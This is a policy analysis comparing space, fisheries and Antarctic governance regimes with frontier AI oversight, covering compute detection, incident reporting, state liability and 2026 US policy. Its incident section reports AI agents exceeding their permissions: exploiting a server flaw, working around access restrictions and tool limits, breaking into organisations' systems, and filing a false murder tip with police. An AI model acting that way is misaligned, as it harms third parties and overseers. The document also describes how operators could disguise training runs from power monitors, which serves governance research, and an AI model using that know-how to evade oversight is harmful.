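Most industrial fishing vessels near the coast were missing from the public data, which supports critics' frequent objection that only cooperative operators take part in registers and tracking. Paolo and colleagues could still count the missing vessels without their skippers' help. Declarations make such a search easier, because investigators can set aside every vessel that matches one and concentrate on the rest.

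Data centres are harder to spot by satellite than ships, because each is one building among millions rather than a metal object on open water. Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would give the same computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier they cite identified every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less.

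Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for much smaller sites through their electricity use. The smallest has 16 H100-equivalents, the lowest threshold in any existing proposal to regulate clusters. It uses roughly twenty times the power of a typical household, so nobody could run it unnoticed on a home electricity meter, but someone could on a commercial or industrial one.

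| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What satellites show | What electricity records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size | One of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres this large worldwide |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | A steady load, but many more sites to check |
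| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | A load like that of millions of mid-size businesses |
| 16 | About 20 households | Nothing distinctive | Too much for a home meter, possible on a business meter |

These figures assume that the operator is not hiding the site. If operators do hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall finds that grid data cannot directly reveal small sites that share a larger host's meter, such as a factory's. Inspectors would have to visit likely hosts, which in many of Parshall's scenarios would take around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes now. A national agency could manage this, but foreign inspectors probably could not, since Antarctic inspections up to 2020 totalled 60.

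How well the method works also depends on who is hiding the site. Parshall has private groups in mind, and a government looking for them can demand the utilities' records. A government that is hiding its own project controls those records and can alter them before anyone else sees them. Other states would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence and records of chip sales.

Developers could also spread a training run across many small sites. A site with 16 H100s working at 40 percent of full speed performs about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in six months, so a hundred such sites could reach the EU threshold, ignoring the computing lost to slow connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) tests this threat by simulating an evader who uses ordinary home internet connections while the authorities search for the sites.

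Missed sites matter more for AI than missed boats do for fishing. If a tracking system overlooks a tenth of a fleet, scientists can estimate the missing catch and lower the quota to compensate. Regulators have no similar way to compensate for missing one dangerous training run. The largest runs are the easiest to find, which helps for now, but as training becomes more efficient, sites that are too small to matter today may become capable of dangerous runs.

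### Telling what a data centre is doing

A data centre's power use gives some clues about what it is computing, which its location alone does not reveal. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm, whereas serving users produces no regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. Five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of the training runs that the operator had not disguised, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day contains 288 such periods, so a site that was not training a model would set off about three false alarms daily, and investigators would need to combine a whole day's readings before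 accusing anyone.

An operator can obscure the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, hiding also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model.

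Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of an Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Disguised training was hardest to detect when small updates to a model were mixed with ordinary inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once the researchers added a rule for the brief dip in power that each update causes. Their probe has to clamp onto the chip's power cables, so inspectors would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there.

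Neither result shows how well monitoring would work in practice, since one comes from simulated data and the other from a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues point out that other kinds of computing with a regular cycle can trigger their detector. Even a perfect detector would show only that a site was training something, not what the model was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as developers get more capability from the computing a model does during use.

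In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress, but think the other three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Staff usually know what their project is for, but how well these three methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

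### Reporting incidents

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to report "immediately" anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. At sea, a flag state must investigate any accident that kills someone or destroys a ship, and send its findings to the International Maritime Organization, whose members can then change the rules for every fleet. AI incidents can be harder to notice than shipwrecks, because an AI agent that misuses a website may leave only a few lines in a log.

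In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several such cases. The company's model Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

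One case became public in more detail because the Philadelphia police described it themselves. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in early October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The delay was closer to twelve weeks, counted from the day of the tip. If the tip had passed the spam filter, detectives could have pursued an innocent person during that time.

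Legal reporting duties would probably not have helped. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the term covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone. The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that is slow to look for incidents can still meet the deadline.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures show how easily a company can miss an incident. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because an error had connected the tests to the open internet. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. In August the company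 found that a fourth break-in had occurred during those tests in January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. People could not read that many transcripts, but a system from outside Anthropic needs to check Claude's search for its own misconduct.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents without the company's help. In September a group called Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, which they were using as a message board. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The discovery is the nearest AI equivalent to spotting an untracked ship by radar, but it was possible only because the agents had posted in public.

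An international incident register could use a short standard form that developers would file with their own government within days. Governments would then share the form without naming the victim. The register would also need a deadline for searching logs, since companies cannot report incidents they have not found. Requests from outsiders can also prompt a search, as when Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

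## Holding governments responsible for private operators

An incident register that operates through national governments depends on how well those governments control their companies. Treaties bind states, and under general international law a state is not responsible for what private people do unless it directed or controlled their conduct. But it must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states, a duty called due diligence. The commons regimes add to these general rules in different ways, and the space treaties go furthest.

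### Authorisation and supervision in space

When states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Article VI, the compromise, lets companies operate but makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of "non-governmental entities". On the usual reading, a company's breach of the treaty counts as a breach by its state, even if the government knew nothing about it. Companies' activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the "appropriate" state.

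In the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, treats that duty as the bare minimum. He acknowledges that the *Woomera Manual*, a guide to the law of military space operations, is more cautious about how far a state is responsible for private activity.

Governments carry out the duty mainly through licences. An American company needs one licence to launch a rocket and another for its satellites' radio frequencies, and regulators attach conditions on matters such as insurance and debris. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to license four satellites from the start-up Swarm Technologies because they were so small that tracking systems might lose them. Swarm launched them a month later anyway, on an Indian rocket, and paid $900,000 to settle the case at the end of 2018. The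 commission had power over Swarm because the company needed American licences for its later satellites, but could not bring the first four back.

Article VI does not define the "appropriate" state, and it can be unclear which state that is when a company has its headquarters in one country and launches from another. It also sets no standard for supervision, so a state with a one-page licence form can say it has complied.

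### Cosmos 954 and liability for damage

Because a satellite can do damage without anyone breaking a rule, Article VII of the treaty makes the "launching state" liable for damage its space objects cause to other states and their people. That term covers a state that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A launch can have several launching states, and the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

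The 1972 Liability Convention sets two standards. Liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant must show that the space object caused the damage but need not show that anyone was careless. For damage in space, the claimant must also prove fault. Satellite operators have accepted the risk, whereas people on the ground have not and can do little to avoid it. Governments bring claims against each other, normally within a year of the damage. If they cannot settle within another year, either side can ask for a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both have agreed.

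On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada. Radioactive debris fell along a path of about 600 kilometres. Canadian and American teams searched the area until October and found some fragments that could have killed anyone who stayed close to them, though there were no known injuries.

The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million. On 23 January 1979, Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway, such as soldiers' regular salaries. The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and does not mention clean-up costs. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that the search had limited this damage. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed, without admitting liability, to pay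 C$3 million, about half of the claim and just over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

Cosmos 954 remains the only well-known claim under the convention, and the facts favoured Canada, since nobody disputed whose satellite it was. The Soviet Union still paid a member of the rival alliance for an accident in which it had admitted no fault. But the sum was trivial for a superpower, so we cannot infer from this case whether a state would pay for a disaster.

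The fault standard has produced even less. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working American one, Iridium 33, and the collision left about two thousand pieces of debris large enough to track. Neither government brought a claim. Fault would have been hard to prove because there were no agreed traffic rules to judge the operators by, and the Lieber Institute article cites the collision as an example of how hard it is to establish cause and fault in orbit. Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had carried Iridium 33.

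### Flag states and how to get around them

The Law of the Sea Convention requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that this is a duty of due diligence. A flag state must have suitable laws, enforce them and investigate reports of illegal fishing, but it is not automatically liable when one of its vessels breaks the rules.

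The convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for foreign owners, account for more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. Critics call such registries "flags of convenience". Some are well run, and Liberian and Marshallese ships do well in European port inspections. But registries compete for fees, and an owner who dislikes one state's rules can often re-register a ship in another within days.

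Port states can act without waiting for the flag state. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, spilled its oil cargo off Brittany, and four years later fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their inspections. They share the results, rank flags by their record and detain unsafe ships, and they can ban a repeat offender from every port in the region. They apply the same standards to ships from states that have not joined the relevant treaties, so owners cannot avoid the standards by reflagging to those states. A 2009 agreement on port measures, in force since 2016, applies the same approach to fishing. A foreign vessel must ask permission before it enters port, and if there is enough evidence that it fished illegally, the port state must keep it out or let it in only for inspection.

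CCAMLR, the Southern Ocean commission, went a step further by controlling the market. Since 2000, its members have required a document for every landing of toothfish, an expensive fish that poachers were taking in large quantities. The scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The ship's master records how much the vessel caught, where and when.
2. The flag state checks the record, for example against satellite positions, and confirms it.
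3. An official in port compares the document with the fish on the quay and signs it.
4. Exporters and importers attach the document to each shipment, and customs officers in participating countries turn away toothfish without one.

CCAMLR estimated the illegal and unregulated catch in its waters at about 33,000 tonnes in 1996–97, around three times the reported catch. The estimate fell below 6,000 tonnes by 1998–99, the season before the scheme began, so the documents cannot explain that drop. Naval patrols and the depletion of some fishing grounds are more likely causes. The estimate rose back above 10,000 tonnes in 2001–02, partly because the scheme was easy to cheat. Captains claimed to have caught more fish in a part of the Indian Ocean outside CCAMLR's waters than its scientists found plausible. In 2003–04 the estimate fell below 3,000 tonnes, after the United States, a major buyer,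 tightened its checks on imports and Australia stepped up its patrols. The documents probably helped, mainly by making illegal fish harder to sell, but patrols and import checks reinforced them.

A few operators carried on. The *Thunder*, which CCAMLR had blacklisted in 2006, kept fishing under a series of names and flags until it sank in 2015, at the end of a 110-day chase by the conservation group Sea Shepherd. A home state that is willing to act can still punish owners who change flags. In 2016 Spain used a law on the conduct of its own nationals to fine people and companies behind other toothfish vessels nearly €18 million.

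### The Antarctic liability annex

The Antarctic Treaty parties chose to make the operator pay. In 2005, after more than a decade of talks, they adopted a liability annex to the Madrid Protocol. It covers environmental emergencies, such as a fuel spill, and applies to national research programmes as well as tour companies. An operator must take precautions, prepare a response plan and act promptly if an emergency occurs. If the operator does not act and another party cleans up, the operator owes that party the cost, whether or not it was at fault. If nobody cleans up, the operator may have to pay what the cleanup would have cost into a common fund.

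The annex caps these bills at three million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $4 million, for an accident that does not involve a ship. The cap for ships rises with tonnage. Neither limit applies if the operator acted recklessly or on purpose. A government that has passed suitable laws and enforced them is not liable for a private operator's failure to respond. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires much more of governments.

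The annex assigns an operator to the state in which it organises its activities, whatever flag its ship flies, a rule that would be useful elsewhere. In November 2007 the cruise ship *Explorer* hit ice and sank off the Antarctic Peninsula. Everyone on board survived, but the ship leaked fuel. It flew the flag of Liberia, which has not joined the Antarctic Treaty, but a company in Toronto ran the tour. If the annex had been in force and Canada had joined it, Canada would have been responsible for regulating the company.

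The annex's rule is fairly modest, but it takes effect only when all 28 states that were Consultative Parties in 2005 have approved it, so any one of them can delay it indefinitely. About two-thirds have approved it, but the United States has not. Most parties run research stations, so approval would expose their own programmes to claims, and serious spills have been too rare to create much pressure to approve it.

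### Which state would answer for a model

Suppose a company in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B and serves it to customers from state C. Someone in state D copies the weights and uses them to shut down a hospital network in state E. Each of the other four governments has a different kind of control, but under general international law E would struggle to hold any of them responsible unless it could show that one of them had directed the attack or failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.

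| State | What its government can control | Nearest commons rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the developer's home | The decisions to train and release, company records, staff | The "appropriate" state in space law | A company can divide its work among countries |
| B, host of the training run | The building, power and chips | The state whose territory a launch uses | May know little about the model |
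| C, host of the service | Customer accounts, logs and access | The port state | Has no hold over a private copy |
| D, where the copy runs | The person running it | The flag state | May be unable or unwilling to act |

A rule modelled on the Liability Convention would let E claim its whole loss from either A or B, since both took part in producing the model, and leave them to divide the cost between them. The risk of such a claim would give B a reason to ask what a company planned to train before letting the work begin, though B might object that it had provided only a site and electricity.

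The main duty is best placed on State A because its government can intervene before training starts and before release, when intervention matters most. The Antarctic annex uses the place where an operator organises its work for the same reason. A frontier developer is also much harder to move than a ship, because it depends on thousands of staff and on data centres that cost billions of dollars. But a small company that modifies someone else's open-weight model could relocate almost as easily as a shipowner changes flags.

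Article VI fits a hosted model fairly well. The developer can watch how customers use the model, correct it or switch it off, so its government can supervise the model's use through the developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, that supervision is no longer possible. State A could still require permission before publication, but after that only D would have any practical control. Holding A liable under a treaty for every later misuse of an open-weight model would amount to asking it to ban open-weight releases, while holding only D liable would leave E dependent on whichever government was least vigilant.

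White makes a related proposal for hacking in the Lieber Institute article. A state would be responsible for harmful cyber operations from its territory, whoever carried them out, so a government could no longer escape responsibility by blaming private hackers. He would judge the state by whether it had authorised or supervised the activity, or had made real efforts to prevent the harm. Victims would not have to prove that a government gave the order, but this test is close to the due-diligence test he hopes to replace. AI agents complicate it further, because an agent may run on servers in one country for a user in another, and both are plausible places of origin.

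Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton also see a need for new law. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) responds to technology leaders' warnings about AI by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. For now, national governments decide how tightly to control their own developers.

### The United States in 2026

Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would be state A in many disputes. Its conduct in 2026 is the best available test of whether a government is able and willing to authorise and supervise frontier developers.

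In early June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order outlined a workable regime but that the president had failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worried more about unchecked power, since the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

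On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even its foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

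The government thus had two of the world's most capable models withdrawn worldwide without a new law or a court case. That is more direct power than most flag states ever use over a ship. But it used that power to keep the models from foreigners, whereas Article VI obliges a state to supervise its companies partly for foreigners' benefit. A government that treats other countries mainly as a security risk may have little interest in protecting them from its own companies.

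Control over access then widened. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews's repost of the story, also reports a White House official's response that the government does not approve private companies' releases. By October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner called the result a licensing system in practice. He also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, foreign testing institutes could lose the early access their checks depend on.

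In late September, after meeting Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made promises of their own by signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points centre on internal controls, outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of each company's board. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it a positive step in many ways. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

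A White House task force has since put some pressure on the signatories. In October it told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing prompted this instruction. In December the task force and the companies agreed that each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

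Flag states have long let private firms, known as classification societies, survey ships on their behalf, even though the shipowners pay for the surveys. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke apart off Brittany, and French courts later convicted the society that had renewed its certificate. The European Union responded to the wreck with stricter rules and outside checks on the societies. AI auditors will face the same conflict of interest. But a flag state that delegates a survey still has a treaty duty to ensure that its ships are safe, whereas the US government has accepted no comparable duty to other states for audits of AI companies.

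Legislation could supply the missing authority, but Duball reports that Trump opposes it and Congress is at an impasse. A law requiring licences to publish model weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

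### Chips, cloud access and markets as substitutes for ports

Other states need some way to act if a developer's home government does not act. With fishing, they can use their ports, because a vessel has to land its catch somewhere. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is advanced chips, which every frontier developer needs and which come from a few companies in a few countries.

The American think tank FDD (2025) argues that controls on chips, memory and networking equipment can delay China's training of frontier models and raise its costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but points out that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models, because more efficient algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. An article in Just Security finds that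 controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

The arguments about chip export controls are mostly about whether the United States can stay ahead, rather than whether the controls make developers safer. A port state applies one standard to every ship, and an owner who repairs a defect can sail again. A Chinese laboratory, by contrast, cannot obtain restricted chips by adopting better safety tests, so the controls give it no reason to adopt them. A rule closer to port inspection would allow sales to any operator whose government accepted agreed inspections, and to no one else. American companies would have to meet the same conditions, or China would see the rule as the existing controls renamed.

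Ships return to port every few weeks or months, but a chip can run for years after delivery without ever coming back, so an export licence provides only one check. Cloud providers can check repeatedly, because they see how much computing a customer rents and can end the service at any time. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other Asian countries when they could not import them. If only some countries set conditions on cloud access, developers will rent in the others, much as shipowners register their ships in lenient countries.

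The European Union already uses its market much as the toothfish documents do. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Companies that want European customers therefore have a strong incentive to comply, but the incentive is weak for a developer that gives its model away.

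For open-weight models, the market is largely hosting sites and cloud providers. Washington is debating whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. A system closer to the catch documents would let a site host any model that came with test results confirmed by the developer's government. That might keep untested models out of most businesses. But a toothfish poacher has to sell the fish to profit, while a criminal who wants a model needs only one copy and can get it from a file-sharing network.

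### Proof, compensation and irreversible harm

State responsibility gives a government a reason to find out what its companies are doing before anything goes wrong. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty probably had more effect through the national licensing laws that followed it than through any claim for compensation, although governments also wanted those laws to protect their own citizens. Under the article, a victim does not have to show that a government ordered the company's actions. A state can also usually pay more than a company, and it cannot avoid a claim by going bankrupt.

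The victim still has to prove what caused the damage. Canada could collect pieces of a Soviet reactor as evidence, but the main evidence of damage by an AI agent may be on the developer's servers, and the victim may hear of it only from the company, as the Philadelphia police did with the false tip. If the attacker used a modified copy of an open-weight model, investigators might not be able to tell which model it was, let alone how much of the harm came from the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards and the person who gave the instructions. A treaty could ease the problem, though only for models that a company hosts, by presuming a state responsible if its developer had failed to keep or hand over the required logs.

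Courts have begun to face similar questions in private cases. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated the state's computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. They have an easier case than a foreign government would, because nobody disputes whose agents were involved and a domestic court can enforce its judgment.

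Some harms have no obvious claimant. In November 1988 the tanker *Odyssey* broke up far out in the North Atlantic and lost more than 130,000 tonnes of oil, one of the largest spills ever. The oil reached no coast, no state could easily show a loss, and the spill did not bring the kind of legal response that follows one near land. Gradual damage from AI, such as a general loss of trust in online information, would be just as diffuse.

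Liability is weakest against the largest harms. If *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *q* the chance that victims can prove their case and collect, *H* the harm, and *L* the most that they could collect, the expected yearly cost to whoever is liable is

E = *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *L*).

In an invented example, a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a claim has a 20 percent chance of success (*q*), and the maximum payment is $50 billion (*L*). The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the expected liability is only $1 million. Fear of a claim would therefore justify spending up to $1 million a year on prevention, a hundredth of what the danger warrants. Compulsory insurance or a larger fund would raise *L*, and better logs would raise *q*. Neither would help after a catastrophe that left no working courts or governments to collect from, and money cannot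 reverse a pandemic.

Authorisation has to be the main safeguard against harms on that scale, as it should have been with Swarm's satellites. A government would need to examine the model and be able to refuse permission before the company trained or released it. Liability is better suited to frequent, limited harms, such as break-ins by badly supervised agents, where victims can repair the damage and states can learn from each claim.

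The superpowers accepted absolute liability in 1972 although nearly all the launches were theirs and the potential victims were everywhere. The United States and China are in a similar position with frontier AI. But in 1972 each superpower could expect few claims, mostly for its own government's launches, and no commission could bind it without its consent. A comparable rule for AI would cover the daily conduct of private companies with customers in almost every country. The two governments would be more likely to accept the rule if it at first covered only hosted models and capped payments. However, the Antarctic annex also has a cap, and it has still not entered into force after 21 years.

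## Assessment before an activity starts, and bans that wait for evidence

Before authorising an activity, a government needs some idea of its effects. In the commons regimes, states may require an assessment in advance, let an industry start small and grow as evidence comes in, or ban the activity until they know enough to regulate it.

### Three tiers of assessment in Antarctica

Annex I of the Madrid Protocol requires an environmental assessment before almost any activity in Antarctica, from building a station to landing tourists. Fishing and whaling fall under other treaties. The expected impact determines how thorough the assessment has to be. The examples below come from a training course by COMNAP (2014), the council of managers of national Antarctic programmes.

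| Expected impact | Assessment | Who reviews it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than minor or transitory | Preliminary check | The proposing state | None given |
| Minor or transitory | Initial Environmental Evaluation | The proposing state; others can ask for a copy | Scientific work, tourism |
| More than minor or transitory | Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation | All parties and the public | A new station, deep ice drilling |

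Only the top tier involves formal review by other countries. Hemmings and Kriwoken (2010), in *High level Antarctic EIA under the Madrid Protocol*, describe the timetable:

1. The proposing state publishes a draft and sends it to all parties and the Committee for Environmental Protection at least 120 days before the next Consultative Meeting.
2. Other states and the public have 90 days to comment.
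3. The committee advises the meeting, which discusses the draft. The proposing state must wait for this discussion before it decides, but no longer than 15 months after it circulated the draft.
4. The state publishes a final evaluation, which must deal with the comments, at least 60 days before work begins.

The 15-month limit stops other governments from blocking a project by discussing it indefinitely. The proposing state makes the final decision, and the committee recorded in 2000 that approval rested solely with national authorities. The review therefore makes a state explain its plans in public but gives nobody else a veto.

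The protocol does not define "minor" or "transitory", and governments disagree about which tier a project belongs in. In 1999 some questioned whether the middle tier was enough for a Russian runway of compacted snow, and in 2003 governments were divided over Estonia's plans for its first station.

### Whether a review has ever stopped a project

By mid-2009 governments had completed 724 initial evaluations and begun or completed 19 comprehensive ones. Hemmings and Kriwoken found that none of the 19 had led a government to cancel its project or change it substantially, although every comprehensive evaluation has to consider the option of not going ahead.

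They say this is mainly because the organisation that wants the project writes the evaluation and, in many countries, also approves it. The National Science Foundation's *Draft Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation for Continuation and Modernization of McMurdo Station Area* (2019), for example, asked readers to send their comments to an official at the foundation, which runs the US Antarctic programme. Usually only three or four governments examine a draft closely. They tend to comment on technical details rather than on whether the project is needed, and are often less critical of powerful states.

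In 1998 the United States met strong opposition to its plan to rebuild its South Pole station. It circulated a draft evaluation in January, but the final version was dated May, before the end of the meeting that was supposed to discuss the draft. Other governments objected almost unanimously, and the evaluation never appeared on the official list. The United States rebuilt the station anyway, though it avoided those procedural failings in its next two evaluations.

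Russia's drilling at Lake Vostok, which lies under more than three kilometres of ice, raised more serious environmental concerns. Scientists feared that the drilling fluid would contaminate a lake that might hold unknown life. In 1996 the Consultative Meeting urged Russia to stop at a safe distance above the water, and Russia halted in 1998 with roughly 130 metres to go. It circulated a draft evaluation a few years later, resumed drilling despite continuing doubts abroad, and reached the lake in February 2012. International pressure probably contributed to the delay.

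The count of 19 may understate the influence of other governments, because a state can change its plans before it circulates a draft. The Czech Republic moved its proposed station to a different island after informal talks with other countries. In 2021 Australia also dropped plans for a 2,700-metre paved runway near its Davis station after environmental and economic assessments, according to the Australian Antarctic Program (2021). The environment minister, quoted by FlightGlobal, cited projected costs, potential environmental impacts and a 20-year construction period. The Lowy Institute's *Opportunity lost* considers cost and engineering the more likely reasons. Australia made the decision itself, while it could still withdraw at fairly low cost.

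### Screening under the BBNJ Agreement

The BBNJ Agreement applies a similar procedure to the high seas. A state must screen a planned activity under its control, which means making a short initial check, if the impact on the sea could exceed the "minor or transitory" level also used in the Antarctic rules, or if the effects are "unknown or poorly understood". The state must carry out a full assessment only if it then has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. The Antarctic rules require their most thorough assessment at a lower level of expected harm.

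If a state decides after screening that an activity does not need a full assessment, it must publish its reasons. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views, which the state must consider. The agreement's scientific body can also make recommendations. The state also decides whether the activity goes ahead, though some negotiators had wanted the Conference of the Parties to make that decision instead.

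The duty continues after approval. If monitoring reveals serious harm that the assessment did not foresee, the state must review its authorisation and require a remedy or halt the activity. There is no record yet of how strictly governments apply these rules.

The "poorly understood" test would matter most for AI. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they train it, so almost every frontier training run would need screening. Current proposals use size instead. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It said a capability threshold might make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute. Size criteria are easy to apply and spare small companies, but they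 would miss a small developer with an unusually efficient method.

### Fisheries that grow only as data arrive

An advance assessment of a fishery would be mostly guesswork, because catching fish is the best way to learn how many there are. In the early 1990s CCAMLR therefore introduced rules that let a fishery expand in steps. A member that wants to fish for a species in an area where CCAMLR lacks the basic data must give notice before it starts. After its first season the fishery becomes "exploratory" and stays in that category until scientists know enough to estimate the stock, judge the effects on other species and recommend a safe catch.

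In the meantime, the Scientific Committee draws up a plan for collecting data. The catch limit should not be much higher than vessels need to carry out that plan, and a member that fails to submit the data has to stop fishing until it does.

For toothfish, crews tag and release some of what they catch, and scientists count how many tagged fish turn up later. If crews release M tagged fish, and vessels later examine C fish and find tags on R of them, the size of the stock is roughly

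N = M × C / R.

If vessels release 3,000 tagged fish and then find 100 tags among the next 100,000 fish they catch, the estimated stock would be about 3 million. The estimate is reliable only if the tagged fish survive and mix with the rest, and if vessels return to the areas where they released the tagged fish.

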